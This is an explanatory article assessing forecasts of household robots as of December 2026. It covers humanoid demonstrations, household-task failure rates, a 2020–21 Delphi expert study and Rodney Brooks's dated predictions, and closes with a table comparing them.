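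At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, robots competed at making beds, serving drinks and tidying rooms. One stopped hanging up laundry to collect a package at the door and then went back to it, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. A few years earlier, that interruption would have been very difficult to handle. Robots also sprinted and high-jumped at the games, but those skills are less relevant to housework. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, compares such machines to a blindfolded gymnast who performs a practised routine beautifully until an unexpected kerb or a small child gets in the way.

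Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives a much lower success rate than Figure's. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots still failed roughly 88 percent of household tasks. Figure tested its robots on three chores they had trained for, whereas a rate for household tasks in general includes many that no robot has practised.

In December 2026, the robots that work in large numbers of homes without help are still vacuum cleaners, mops and lawn mowers. Dreame, a Chinese company, shipped 1.5 million robot vacuums in the first three months of the year. 1X's humanoid, NEO, will arrive with what the company calls basic autonomy.

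### Forecasts made since 2018

Few modern forecasters of household robots say exactly what would count as success, a weakness their predecessors shared. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the Delphi method, as the RAND panel of 1964 had. They asked 65 experts in Britain and Japan what share of the time people spend on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, and 57 of them revised at least some of their estimates in the last round.

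On average, forecasters expected that 27 percent of the time spent on housework and care could be automated within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year forecast was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for caring for people. Individual tasks ranged from 59 percent for grocery shopping to 21 percent for the physical care of children.

The five-year forecast period ended between September 2025 and June 2026. For chores that involve handling things, the forecast was almost certainly too high, since none of the six such chores in Rivière and Denain's review had got beyond the laboratory by then. The overall figure is harder to judge. Lehdonvirta and colleagues defined automation as any use of AI technology, which could include an app that orders groceries. They also averaged the 17 tasks without weighting them by the time each takes, and they asked what could be automated, not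 what families would have bought.

The experts' estimates of the ten-year average ranged from 9 to 72 percent. British experts were more optimistic than Japanese ones, and men were more optimistic than women in Britain but less optimistic in Japan. The experts were told to consider only technical feasibility, but many wrote about cost and about what families would accept. One thought that most manual tasks could be automated if people designed a suitable environment around them, and that the real bottleneck was expense. Srinivasa's distinction between factories and homes amounts to much the same point.

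On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated forecasts, most of them in the form "no earlier than", and promised to score them every year until 2050. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture, no earlier than 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He also expected dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040.

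In the summer of 2026, Brooks reviewed the list in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated the home-navigating robot and that even his dates for the two products might be too early. He dismissed many demonstrations as "humanoid theater" on film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. He also marked two forecasts as correct about 18 months before their deadline. They were that, before 2028, no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and no robot would carry packages from a delivery vehicle into a house.

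Figure's test followed within about two months, in real homes with unfamiliar furniture and narrow spaces beside the beds. It addresses part of Brooks's complaint, but it covered only three chores, and its rules did not require the robot to climb stairs or work around a family. Even if the test counts as the demonstration he had in mind, it happened in the first year he allowed, so his forecast holds. A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, because it fails only if the technology comes sooner than expected. Brooks still deserves credit, since many people in 2018 thought his dates far too pessimistic, and he now thinks they were slightly too optimistic.

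Company founders made bolder forecasts in 2026, with shorter timelines. IBTimes UK reported that Elon Musk expected Tesla's Optimus to be washing, drying and putting away the dishes in 12 to 18 months. GigaAI plans to offer free trials of the S1 in homes in Wuhan in the first half of 2027 and to sell it for about $15,000 from June. Gajewski expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

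| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues' experts, 2020–21: 27% of domestic work time automatable | 2025–26 | Too high for chores that involve handling things | Expert judgement |
| The same experts: 39% automatable | 2030–31 | Not yet due | Expert judgement |
| Brooks, 2018: laboratory robot that can get around almost any home | No earlier than 2026 | Holds, whether or not Figure's test counts | Pace of earlier technologies |
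| Brooks, 2018: such a robot on sale at a high price | No earlier than 2030 | Not yet due | Pace of earlier technologies |
| GigaAI, 2026: S1 in shops at about $15,000 | June 2027 | Not yet due | Company plan and demonstrations |
| Musk, 2026: Optimus does the dishes | 2027 to mid-2028 | Not yet due | Company plan and prototypes |
| Gajewski, 2026: robot that assembles copies of itself | By 2028 | Not yet due | Recent progress of general AI models |

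### Trends or demonstrations?

None of these forecasts is based on a measured trend in how well robots do chores, and Brooks reasons from history. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis in 2012, but in 2026 Waymo's fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. He thinks a new idea typically takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software then takes about twenty more to spread widely. Robot vacuums spread a little faster, reaching a fifth of worldwide vacuum cleaner sales 14 years after the first Roomba.

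Household robots may develop faster than the comparison with driverless cars suggests. A driverless car has to be safe from its first day among the public, but a robot that folds a towel badly does no harm and can try again. Robots that learn from recordings of their own work could also improve faster than robot vacuum cleaners did. But a humanoid that can fall on a toddler has a safety problem much like the car's, and Brooks expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to be near people beyond 2036 unless somebody invents new kinds of mechanism for them.

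Robots passed Benjie Holson's tests for humanoids within months, sooner than he had expected, according to Scientific American. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time across those tests, so someone who saw only the successful videos would overestimate how reliable the robots are.

There are now measurements that could support a better forecast. Dyna has tracked how its scores rise with the amount of human video, and Figure's comparison shows how much such video can help in homes the robot has never entered. Neither company has yet published several years of results on the same chores, so nobody can plot progress in housework as Moravec plotted computer speed. Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for the American company Apptronik, told Fast Company that a humanoid might well enter some homes in 2026, but that "it won't get anything done".
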